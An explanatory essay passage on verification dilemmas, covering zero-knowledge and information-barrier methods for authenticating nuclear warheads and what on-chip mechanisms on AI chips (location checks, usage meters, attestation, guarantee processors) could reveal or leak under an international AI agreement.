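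Even a program that works as agreed can reveal more than the parties intended. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues consider an imaginary item that contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wants to hide which of the two it is. The barrier shows only "valid" or "invalid", depending on whether a count rate is within an agreed range. If the range was too wide, the answer could reveal nearly 0.8 of the possible 1 bit of information about the second isotope to an inspector with the most helpful background knowledge. For example, an inspector who knew that the container held either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium would learn the isotope from a "valid" result. For the imaginary item, a narrower range revealed very little about the isotope but still gave the inspector useful evidence that the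 item was genuine.

### What each approach can measure

| Design | Measurement | Main remaining weakness | What its builders have tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 instrument | Gamma rays in 12 energy bands | Replaced chip, card or program | Small laboratory sources |
| Analogue barrier | Neutrons in agreed time windows | Rigged detector or generator; altered window settings | Uranium and tungsten |
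| VNIITF's Trusted Processor | Gamma rays and neutrons | A trigger carried by the radiation | The 2007 paper describes a design without test results |
| Host's hardware with inspector's firmware | Many kinds, depending on the detector and program | Hardware that does not follow the firmware | Still in development in 2024 |

The divided designs are more flexible because a new program can perform a different analysis on the same hardware. Changing the analogue barrier's windows requires physically adjusting the circuit, and using more windows at once requires more circuitry. But simple equipment may be able to do more than its critics expect. VNIITF's designers wanted a processor capable of at least 100 million floating-point operations per second, mainly to analyse gamma-ray spectra. Kütt and Glaser report that the UK–Norway barrier calculated a plutonium ratio with an 8-bit chip running at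 16 megahertz, so the task probably does not require so much computing power.

Kowitt and colleagues fairly object that old computers reduce the problem without removing it, because someone still has to authenticate the software. The original 6502 is a counterexample to their other claim, that all digital platforms contain parts smaller than a micrometre. An old computer is quicker and easier to adapt than an analogue circuit, but it leaves more to check.

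The two approaches also have different weaknesses. If a host tampers with a simple circuit, an inspector who opens it has a good chance of finding the change. The greater danger is that the host will cheat elsewhere, such as in the detector, or present a fake that the limited measurement can't distinguish from a warhead. With the divided processor, the inspector still depends on a complex chip from the host. The inspector's firmware limits what an honest host's hardware will do, but it doesn't prove that the host is honest. The division helps the host more, because the host controls the part that could transmit its secrets.

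None of the tests of the 6502 instrument or the analogue barrier involved a warhead. Polack and colleagues note that no treaty has allowed measurements to confirm that an object is a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues expect real weapon components to be harder to measure than flat pieces of uranium. The components' more complicated shapes might require a different second window, and small differences in how the parties positioned two genuine items could make one of them fail.

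## Measurements that never record the secret

Most of the devices described so far collect secret data and then hide it. The Trilateral Initiative had failed to find a measurement that never collects the secret. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed one based on an idea from cryptography. If it works, the first premise of the dilemma no longer holds, and the inspector can see all the data.

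### Two bags of marbles

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers invented such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements, but the proofs can in principle be applied to any computation, including an AI model's. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) lists three requirements for a proof about a warhead. The proof must pass every genuine warhead (completeness), raise an alarm on every hoax (soundness), and reveal nothing else about an honest host's weapon (zero knowledge). Radiation counts vary by chance, so a real measurement can meet the first two requirements only with high probability.

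Glaser and his co-authors explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them to confirm that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets.

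Suppose each bag holds 70 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 5,213. Bob counts 5,283 in both. He has good reason to believe that the bags match, but he has learned almost nothing about how many marbles they hold, because he never knew the buckets' starting count. If the bags held 70 and 80, Alice would need a pair of buckets whose starting counts differed by ten to make the totals match, and there would be only a one-in-ten chance that Bob left that pair uncounted.

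### Loading the detectors with a negative

The 2012 proposal replaced the buckets with hypothetical electronic detectors. The version that Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in 2014 uses detectors without electronics. Each is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of superheated droplets, which stay liquid until something disturbs them. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a bubble large enough to photograph. The bubbles remain, so the count in a tube accumulates over several exposures.

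The host loads the tubes in advance with the negative of the image it expects from a genuine warhead. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection would work:

1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles a tube should show if nothing is in the beam, for example 1,000.
2. The host makes a batch of tubes. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to check their calibration.
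3. The host, working alone, exposes sets of tubes to neutrons. Each tube gets the difference between 1,000 and the count the host expects behind a genuine warhead. This is the preload.
4. The inspector chooses an angle and a neutron energy. The host brings out the preloaded sets for that choice, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind each item under inspection.
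5. A generator sends neutrons through the items into the tubes, and both sides monitor its output.
6. Both sides count the bubbles. A genuine item brings every tube to about 1,000.
7. The inspector picks some of the used tubes for another test. Pressure turns their bubbles back into droplets, and a new exposure shows whether they respond as they should.

Suppose one tube is behind a dense part of the warhead that lets through enough neutrons to form 400 bubbles. Its preload is 600, so the total is 1,000. Another tube, behind a thinner part, gets 800 bubbles from neutrons and has a preload of 200, so its total is also 1,000. The inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. Random variation gives each total a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. If a hoax lets through enough neutrons to form 500 bubbles in the first tube, the total is 1,100, more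 than three standard deviations too high.

The host could prepare a set with a preload of 500 to match the hoax, but this works only if the inspector puts that set behind the hoax. If the inspector swaps the sets, the reference warhead gives 400 + 500 = 900 and the hoax gives 500 + 600 = 1,100. With one reference warhead and one hoax, the host has a 50% chance of passing the first round and about a 3% chance of passing all five.

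With more items, the host's best strategy is to present a single hoax or to make every item except the reference a hoax. In either case, the chance that the inspector happens to match all the sets correctly is 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of items including the reference. If a wrong match escapes notice with probability β, the host succeeds with a probability of at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

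Philippe and colleagues get 19% for ten items and a β of 10%, which they think may be low enough to deter a host. Repeating the test lowers this figure.

A host could also preload every set with 550, halfway between the two correct values. The inspector's choice of sets would then make no difference. The reference would give 950 and the hoax 1,050, each only 1.6 standard deviations from the expected 1,000, which could easily go unnoticed with one tube. But after four repetitions, the hoax's combined count would be 4,200 instead of 4,000, with a standard deviation of only 63.

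### Why the preload has to be noisy

The preload must also vary at random, or the inspector could learn the secret from the spread of the totals. Suppose the host put exactly 600 bubbles in the first tube and exactly 200 in the second. Only the number of bubbles made by neutrons passing through the warhead would vary. Both totals would average 1,000, but the first would have a standard deviation of √400 = 20 and the second √800, or about 28. After a few dozen inspections, the inspector could tell the two spreads apart and estimate how much each part of the warhead lets through.

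If the host creates the preload with neutrons as well, the preload also varies by chance. Each tube's variance then equals its expected count, which is 600 + 400 for the first tube and 200 + 800 for the second. The two totals have the same average and spread, so the inspector could have generated equally informative numbers without taking the measurement.

This depends on an accurate preload, which the host calculates from its own image of a warhead. That image contains random errors, and if the host reuses it many times, the errors will show up as small, steady differences between tubes. The host can reduce the errors by taking a longer exposure at the start.

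### Cubes of aluminium and steel

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood represented a warhead. A neutron generator stood on one side and a row of seven tubes on the other. For each arrangement, the team exposed the tubes ten times for about four minutes each and added up the bubbles. The expected total was 1,191 per tube.

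They scored each arrangement with a chi-square sum over the seven tubes, like the one the 6502 instrument uses for its energy bands. A matching item should score about 7.

| Item under the hood | Score | Chance that a matching item would score this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453 | Negligible |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Negligible |
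| One steel cube removed | 88 | Negligible |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method found the larger changes easily, but the last result is borderline. If the parties rejected every item that scored this high, about one genuine item in 77 would fail. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests in such cases, and more bubbles would also help. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and honest preloads, so it tested the physics of the method but not the random pairing meant to catch a cheating host.

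Some materials are also hard to tell apart with fast neutrons. Vavrek and his co-authors object that the original method alone could not distinguish weapon material from a well-chosen substitute. Measurements at other neutron energies might solve this, but the 2016 experiment did not include any.

### Identifying isotopes behind a secret foil

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead proposes a method that identifies isotopes very well but lets the inspector see data that depend on the secret. The method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs gamma rays of particular energies and then emits gamma rays itself. Uranium-238, for example, does this at 2.176 million electronvolts.

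A gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead, where each isotope removes some of the rays at its own energies. The remaining rays hit a foil that contains the same isotopes, and the foil emits new rays towards germanium detectors. More uranium in the warhead makes the uranium peaks from the foil weaker. But the peaks also depend on how much uranium the foil contains, which only the host knows, so a weak peak could mean a lot of uranium in the warhead or very little in the foil. The inspector can still compare two items measured with the same foil.

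In their 2018 experiment, Vavrek and colleagues used plates of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic as stand-ins for genuine warheads, and made hoaxes by replacing the uranium with lead. They set the alarm to go off at a difference of three standard deviations. The three hoaxes with no uranium differed from the genuine items by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations, and one that kept half its uranium differed by 4.6. A genuine item measured again the next day differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed slightly. Each measurement took about an hour.

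Real warheads are thicker, and the useful peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are weaker. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a facility with a much stronger beam and 30 detectors, costing about $5 million, could detect a lead hoax in 15–20 minutes per angle for one uranium design. The hardest plutonium design they considered would take about five hours.

The paper acknowledges that the method is not zero-knowledge. An isotope produces several peaks, and an inspector who treated each one as an equation might be able to solve for the amount of uranium in the warhead. The host could prevent this by putting extra plates of unknown thickness in the beam, so that the inspector could calculate only the combined amount in the warhead and plates. The foil would no longer need to be secret.

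If the foil is secret, its custody matters a great deal to the inspector. A lead hoax absorbs too few resonant gamma rays, which makes the peaks too strong, but the host could weaken them by secretly switching to a foil with less uranium. Vavrek and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides guard the foil between measurements. Neither side can leave the other alone with it, so the foil poses much the same problem as an information barrier, although it is far simpler.

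Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used a secret filter and, like the later analogue barrier, slow neutrons. Their reference object was a cylinder of 90% molybdenum and 10% tungsten, which stood in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. In runs of about five minutes, they easily detected cylinders with the wrong proportions. They also made a box that matched the cylinder's thickness of each metal along the beam. It passed when it faced the beam but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. This shows why the inspector should choose the angle at random. The host supplies a new filter for each angle so the inspector can't combine the results to work out what is inside. The method suits a bare plutonium pit best, because the explosives in a complete warhead would stop most of the slow neutrons.

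### What the inspector still has to trust

Marleau (2015) applied both halves of the dilemma to the Princeton method in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a set of slides for a meeting in Beijing. The host is well protected because it controls the preload, the measurement and the result. But the inspector must still ask whether a relevant measurement took place.

A host could cheat by filling every tube with 1,000 bubbles before the measurement and preventing it from responding to any more neutrons. Each tube would then show 1,000 bubbles whatever was in front of it. The inspector can't detect this by counting the bubbles beforehand, because the preload is secret. Testing some of the tubes afterwards would reveal whether any of those had been permanently disabled. But the tubes' response depends on temperature, so the inspector would also have to make sure nobody had chilled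 them during the measurement.

Marleau and Krentz-Wee (2017), in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, conclude that a detector can no longer be authenticated once it is preloaded, because it then physically contains the secret. The detector's tubes never record an image of the warhead, but they hold its negative before the measurement starts.

The usual way to reassure an inspector is to show that the equipment rejects a fake, but here that would be dangerous for the host. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia point out in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, that any mismatch exposes part of the preload. An honest mistake has the same effect. If the generator delivered only half the agreed neutrons, the tubes in the earlier example would total 800 and 600 instead of 1,000 each, and the difference would show which parts of the warhead are dense.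 A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal its edges. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up to a visible pattern over many.

Repetition is also slower than in cryptography, where a computer can repeat a challenge in seconds. The Sandia experts thought that each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and that more than a few dozen per item would be unrealistic. They found the inspector's last-minute choice of detectors more promising than the analogy with cryptography, because it could also work with other kinds of equipment.

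One way to give the inspector more access would be to empty the preloaded detectors into a box and let the inspector read their counts without knowing their positions. Marleau and Krentz-Wee simulated this with an image of a hollow rectangle and rejected the idea, because the counts still revealed that the object covered about 230 pixels and roughly how many neutrons it emitted.

They also considered subtracting the images of two warheads as the neutrons arrived. If the warheads were identical, the difference would average zero everywhere, but its noise would still reveal which spots were bright. A bright spot with 100 counts in each image gives a difference with a standard deviation of about 14, while a dark spot with 25 counts gives about 7. Adding complementary images avoids this problem, and their next design does so without a preload.

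### CONFIDANTE

Sandia's CONFIDANTE has a neutron detector inside a rotating plastic cylinder full of holes. Each half of the cylinder has plastic where the other half has holes. The reference warhead stands on one side of the cylinder and the item under inspection on the opposite side. Whenever a hole exposes part of one object to the detector, plastic covers the same part of the other.

Suppose a part sends 100 neutrons a minute to the detector through a hole and 60 through plastic. Two identical parts always give 160 together. If the same part of the second item emits 20% more, the total alternates between 172 and 180 as the cylinder turns. To detect such changes, Marleau and Krentz-Wee calculate

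*Y* = variance ÷ mean − 1,

which is close to zero if the counts vary only at random.

A match produces only random counts throughout the measurement, so the inspector could in theory run the instrument and see all its data. The inspector could also put their own small neutron source nearby and check that it appeared in the image. This would show that the detector was working during the actual measurement, which the Princeton method can't do.

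At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the team placed two hemispherical shells of plutonium dioxide on opposite sides of the prototype. *Y* was 0.018 with the shells facing the same way and 0.229 with one turned on its side. In 10,000 simulated repetitions of each measurement, *Y* averaged 0.043 for the matching shells and 0.138 for the mismatched ones, but the results overlapped enough that a cut-off halfway between the averages would misjudge about one case in six of each kind. Marleau and Krentz-Wee expect longer measurements to improve on this. Vavrek and colleagues note that Sandia had not shown that CONFIDANTE could detect a hoax with a neutron source of similar shape and strength.

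Misalignment remains a risk for the host. Moving one of two small californium sources by 2.5 degrees raised *Y* from 0.233 to 0.555, and with real warheads a similar misalignment could reveal their outlines. Marleau and Krentz-Wee suggest that a host worried about this could show the inspector only *Y*. This would protect the host, but the inspector would again have to trust a circuit that turns hidden data into a single number. The circuit would at least be simple, and the inspector could use their own source to help test it. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with a spherical mask and a simple alarm.

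### How much an inspector learns

None of these methods is perfectly secret in practice, so a host needs a way to compare how much they leak. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* measures how much closer the inspector's beliefs move to the truth. If the inspector gave the correct design a 25% chance before the measurement and a 50% chance afterwards, they have learned log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit. If the chance instead fell to 12.5%, they have learned −1 bit. Entropy, the more common measure, depends only on how certain the inspector is, so growing confidence in a wrong answer can count as learning.

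The average amount the inspector learns has two parts. "Natural learning" depends on how strongly the data are related to the secret, and the host can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. "Corrective learning" depends on how wrong the inspector's expectations were, which the host has to guess. Natural learning is therefore a minimum, and there is no general maximum, so a host that relied on natural learning alone could seriously underestimate the leak.

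In a simulation of 10,000 warheads in which the host scrambled the data with a secret number, the inspector's estimate was wrong by 9.5 on average, when the average true value was 40. Such protection lasts only while the secret is kept. For example, an inspector who kept the spectra from the MIT method could analyse them after finding out what was in the foil.

This measure helps with certification but does little for authentication. It also assumes that the host knows exactly how the measurement works, so it would miss a leak from an unnoticed misalignment. The paper describes a tension between privacy and catching hoaxes, because more open data make hoaxes easier to identify. A matching measure for catching hoaxes was still in development.

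### The reference warhead

All these methods compare one object with another, so they need a genuine reference item, as template systems do. The Sandia experts saw no way to avoid this, since the host could present identical items that were all empty containers. Physics World raises the related danger that a host might make the preload from a decoy. Random pairing would expose this if one of the items was genuine, but not if they were all copies of the decoy.

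Yan and Glaser suggest choosing the reference at random from deployed missiles, which would help. But Vavrek and colleagues consider the full solution an open question, because it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its weapons.

The Princeton method and CONFIDANTE also need the reference warhead in the room for every comparison, whereas TRIS needs it only once because it stores a template. Inspectors using either of the first two methods would have to make sure nobody had swapped the warhead between visits, perhaps for years, while it stayed in the host's custody, protected by seals. Unlike a detector, the warhead has no duplicate that inspectors can take home and open.

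## What mechanisms on AI chips could reveal

An agreement on AI would raise the same dilemma, with chips in place of warheads. The host would be the company or state that runs a data centre. The inspector might want to know whether the host had trained a larger model than the parties allowed. The inspector could find out through an on-chip mechanism, a function built into an AI chip or its package that reports on or restricts how the host uses the chip. The host would have to certify the mechanism before accepting it, just as it would certify a detector before letting it near a warhead.

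### The secrets inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, has 80 billion transistors. A language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights, which the chip combines with numbers representing a text to predict what comes next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions, while inference uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. A large model needs many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results.

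The weights are the most obvious secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights of one byte each fill a terabyte, while a useful description of the algorithms and training methods might fit in 100 kilobytes. These include the program, the mixture of training data, and settings such as how quickly the weights change. The chips also process customers' data, such as medical records, which the host may have promised to protect. The pattern and timing of the chips' work can be sensitive too, even if nobody sees the data.

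Some secrets are single facts about a model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model answered a request, lists what its proofs must hide. Besides the weights, the list includes the number of layers, their width, the format of the model's numbers, any hidden instructions, and whether the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to only a few specialised parts of the model.

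The proposed mechanisms would handle very different amounts of this information:

| Mechanism | What the inspector learns | What the mechanism must see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | The chip's identity and the time its replies take | A bill before the US Congress could require it |
| Usage meter | How many operations the chip performed | A count of operations | Counters exist, but secure meters need research |
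| Licence | The host has not exceeded its allowance | The licence and a count of operations | Proposed |
| Attestation | Which chip, firmware and program are running | The firmware and program as they load | On the market |
| Workload classification | Whether the chip is training a model, answering requests or doing something else | Power use, memory traffic and similar signals | Works when the host cooperates |
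| Guarantee processor | Whether the work follows agreed rules | All data entering and leaving the chip | Proposed |

### Location checks

The usual way to check a chip's location is to time a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a private key so that another machine can't answer for it. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that this method is harder to fool than satellite positioning, though much less precise.

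The host benefits if the location check is imprecise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the check might reveal only a chip's general location. But each additional server narrows the area, and frequent checks would show when the host moved its chips or switched them off. The code that replies must also accept messages from outside, so a bug in it could let an attacker into the chip. A hidden function could encode other data in the reply or its timing.

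Location checks may soon become law as an export control rather than as part of a treaty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a Georgetown University researcher, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The researcher's team compared several ways to locate chips, and only physical inspections and timed signals met its standards for security, accuracy and repeated use.

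CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition of these mechanisms, which is broad enough to include periodic audits of the buildings that house the chips, so the act might not add anything to a chip. The government would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

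The semiconductor industry's association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In November, Congress was considering adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. The defence bill had not yet passed, so the Chip Security Act was still a proposal.

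Even if the act passes, foreign buyers will have no formal role in certifying the mechanism and can only decide whether to buy the chip.

### Meters and licences

A usage meter would help enforce a limit on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures or voluntary cooperation, with no independent technical check.

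The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a meter when the host is hostile, because their designers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them. Another design would spread 10,000 small circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add fewer than 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of an H100's total. Each circuit would hold an allowance that fell with every authorised calculation, and the chip would need a signed licence to continue.

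A single total from the chips' counters reveals very little about the host's work, but it can't tell the inspector whether the host trained one large model or a hundred small ones. The inspector would probably want separate counts for each job or group of chips, which would show how the host organises its work. Counts taken many times a second would reveal even more, because the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic changes as the calculation moves through a model's layers. If a fault let one data centre customer read another's counters, a competitor could learn the same things.

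A chip that runs on a licence may not need to send the inspector a report. The inspector sees only the host's requests for new licences, but a host that asks twice as often is probably using its chips twice as much. Issuing licences on a fixed schedule would remove this clue.

A licence system can also stop the chip, which is the greater danger. This could happen deliberately, through a hidden function, or accidentally, through a faulty clock or lost key. A host whose hospitals depend on these chips could therefore refuse to certify a licence system even if it leaked nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements, of which three include offline licences and four include kill-switches.

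None of these mechanisms is ready for use in a treaty. Ansari judges that secure metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and that wide deployment would take another four years.

### Attestation and protected programs

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, configuration or running software. It typically works as follows:

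1. The manufacturer gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The chip calculates hashes of its firmware and of the program it is about to run.
3. The inspector sends a new random number, which prevents the host from reusing an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the number. The inspector checks the signature and certificate, then compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.

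According to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, existing products can prove that an Nvidia chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. They can also prove which program is running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using such an environment to test one country's AI model on behalf of another. Both sides would approve the test program, which would read the secret weights and release only the score. An article in Lawfare compares this with a nuclear inspection and argues that a program has an advantage over a human inspector because the parties can design it to erase everything it does not need to report. The program would serve as an information barrier, and the attestation would show that the approved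 program was running.

The hashes themselves can leak information. If the host's settings file has a million plausible versions, the inspector could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before the chip hashes it. Even then, a changed hash would reveal that the host had changed something.

The approved program might also disclose too much. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attestation shows the specified code ran, but not that it enforced the right disclosure rules. A test program that returned all of the model's answers instead of the score could pass attestation.

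### Recognising the type of work

An inspector may only need to know whether the chips are training a model or answering requests. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power use, network traffic and processor activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used only the current drawn by one Nvidia H200, recorded in 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Its classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the current changes distinctively when the chip updates the weights. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead compared the current with recordings of permitted work,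 much as a template system does with a warhead.

Similar signals can reveal much more, which is a risk for the host. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered models' structure and weights from physical signals. Other studies reconstructed users' text from how a mixture-of-experts model routed it among its experts. The host would therefore want the classifier to run beside the sensor and release only its result.

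The host could also ask for a slower sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but cutting that to about 39,000, a 256-fold reduction, hardly affected their results. A slower sensor would give a dishonest inspector less data, but the data would not be harmless. Most of the signal from AI work is below about 20 kilohertz, and a sensor that recorded enough of it to identify training might also record enough to reveal other things.

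Inspectors have their own reason to prefer an external sensor. The host controls the software that reads the chip's built-in sensors, so it could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work.

### Guarantee processors

The most ambitious proposal is to add a second processor that monitors the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) call this approach FlexHEG. The "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. According to Ansari's summary of the design, the guarantee processor would monitor all instructions and data that enter or leave the chip. It could count operations, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and save parts of the chip's memory to compare with the host's declaration.

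An inspector could use such a processor to answer many more questions than a meter could, but it would handle almost every secret the host has, so the dilemma's first premise, that the device must handle the secret, would apply fully. The processor would be designed to disclose little. It would create a signed receipt for each piece of work, then combine many receipts into one that contained only what the inspector needed.

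A fault in an on-chip mechanism could be much more serious than one in a simple meter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights. If a bug exposed full memory snapshots from the 13 chips holding a model of that size, the whole model could leak at once.

A hidden function would also be hard to notice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers having the guarantee processor encrypt the data passing through it. Encrypted data look random, so the host could not tell from the traffic alone whether the processor had added anything. The report suggests publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips, but the limits of chip teardown would apply to this check.

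In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought companies could probably design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed the approach among those that require research and have no working prototypes.

### How long a leak would take

Suppose an inspector has planted a hidden channel in one of these mechanisms. The time needed to steal a secret is its size divided by the channel's speed. At 1 kilobit a second, a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take about 250 years to steal, while a 100-kilobyte training recipe (800,000 bits) would take about 13 minutes.

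| Speed of the hidden channel | 1 terabyte of weights | 100-kilobyte recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years | 13 minutes |
| 1 bit a second | 250,000 years | 9 days |
| 1 bit a minute | 15 million years | 18 months |

Limiting how much data can leave therefore protects weights far better than algorithms. If a company replaces its model every six months, a limit of 500 kilobits a second is just low enough to stop a complete copy from leaking in that time. Keeping the recipe from leaking for a year would require a limit of about one bit every 39 seconds. No practical limit would protect a single fact, such as whether the model is a mixture of experts, because that takes only one bit to send.

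An AI chip's instructions and data reveal much of the recipe. The recipe is partly protected because the chip receives compiled instructions from an ordinary processor and may never hold the full program or the researchers' notes.

The limit must cover the whole data centre. If 100,000 chips each leaked a different part of the weights at 1 kilobit a second, all the weights would leak in about 22 hours.

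A hidden channel can use the agreed reports, so it doesn't need a separate link. Some common types of digital signature include a number that the chip is supposed to generate at random. A rigged chip could use this number to carry about 256 bits of secret data, which someone who knew the chip's private key could recover. With one signed report an hour, a single chip would take about 130 days to leak the recipe, but 1,000 chips working together would take about three hours. The host would see only valid signatures. It could close this channel by requiring a type of signature that allows only one valid result for each message.

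The answers can also carry data. A classifier with three possible answers conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per answer. If hidden code set the answers and the classifier gave one every five seconds, sending the recipe would take about a month. This would be easier to catch, because the host knows what work its chips are doing and could compare the answers with it.

### What permitted reports give away

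A mechanism with no hidden function can still reveal more than the host intended. Suppose the host reports the use of 20,000 chips every week. The figures rise sharply, stay high for twelve weeks and then fall. The inspector can guess that the host has trained a new model and may soon release it. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total was

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.26 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

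The inspector can also combine this with another report to estimate the size of the model, which neither report contained. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, the word or part of a word that a model processes at a time. If the host has declared 10 trillion tokens of training text, the model has about 5.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹³), or roughly one trillion weights. For a mixture of experts, this figure would be the number of weights active at a time.

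Smaller jobs can also be informative. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* argues that the timing of jobs can leak a research strategy even if every channel carrying data or models is sealed. A competitor that saw many short experiments followed by one long run might infer that the host had found a method worth scaling up.

More detailed reports can expose the training data. In a mixture of experts, a router decides which parts of the model process each token. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) tested whether records of these decisions help an outsider tell if a particular text was in the training set. Even a heavily restricted record let the outsider identify 1.75 percentage points more of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gain is small, but a host might have accepted the record as harmless information about how the model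 spreads its work.

### Reporting less

A host can limit such inferences by reporting less often and less precisely. For example, it could report once a year whether any training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, without giving the total or the dates. The parties would have to fix this threshold in advance. If the inspector could choose a new threshold each time, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the range of possible totals about a thousandfold.

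The FlexHEG receipts would work this way only if the guarantee processor could determine the answer automatically. For questions that need human judgement, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting the inspector's representative see the data in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. That would protect the weights well but would do much less for an algorithm, since an expert may need to remember only one idea. The report suggests an AI agent might eventually replace the representative, with stronger guarantees about what it passes on.

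Cryptographic proofs could reduce disclosure further. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a particular response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. In *FlashProve-Next*, anyone could check a proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights or the hidden instructions. The proof would allow small errors, as long as the fraction of the computation outside the permitted tolerance stayed below a public threshold.

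These proofs ease the inspector's problem because they depend on mathematics rather than on a key inside the host's chip. But they cover only the responses the host chooses to prove. A host could prove every response it gave its customers and still train a forbidden model on other chips.

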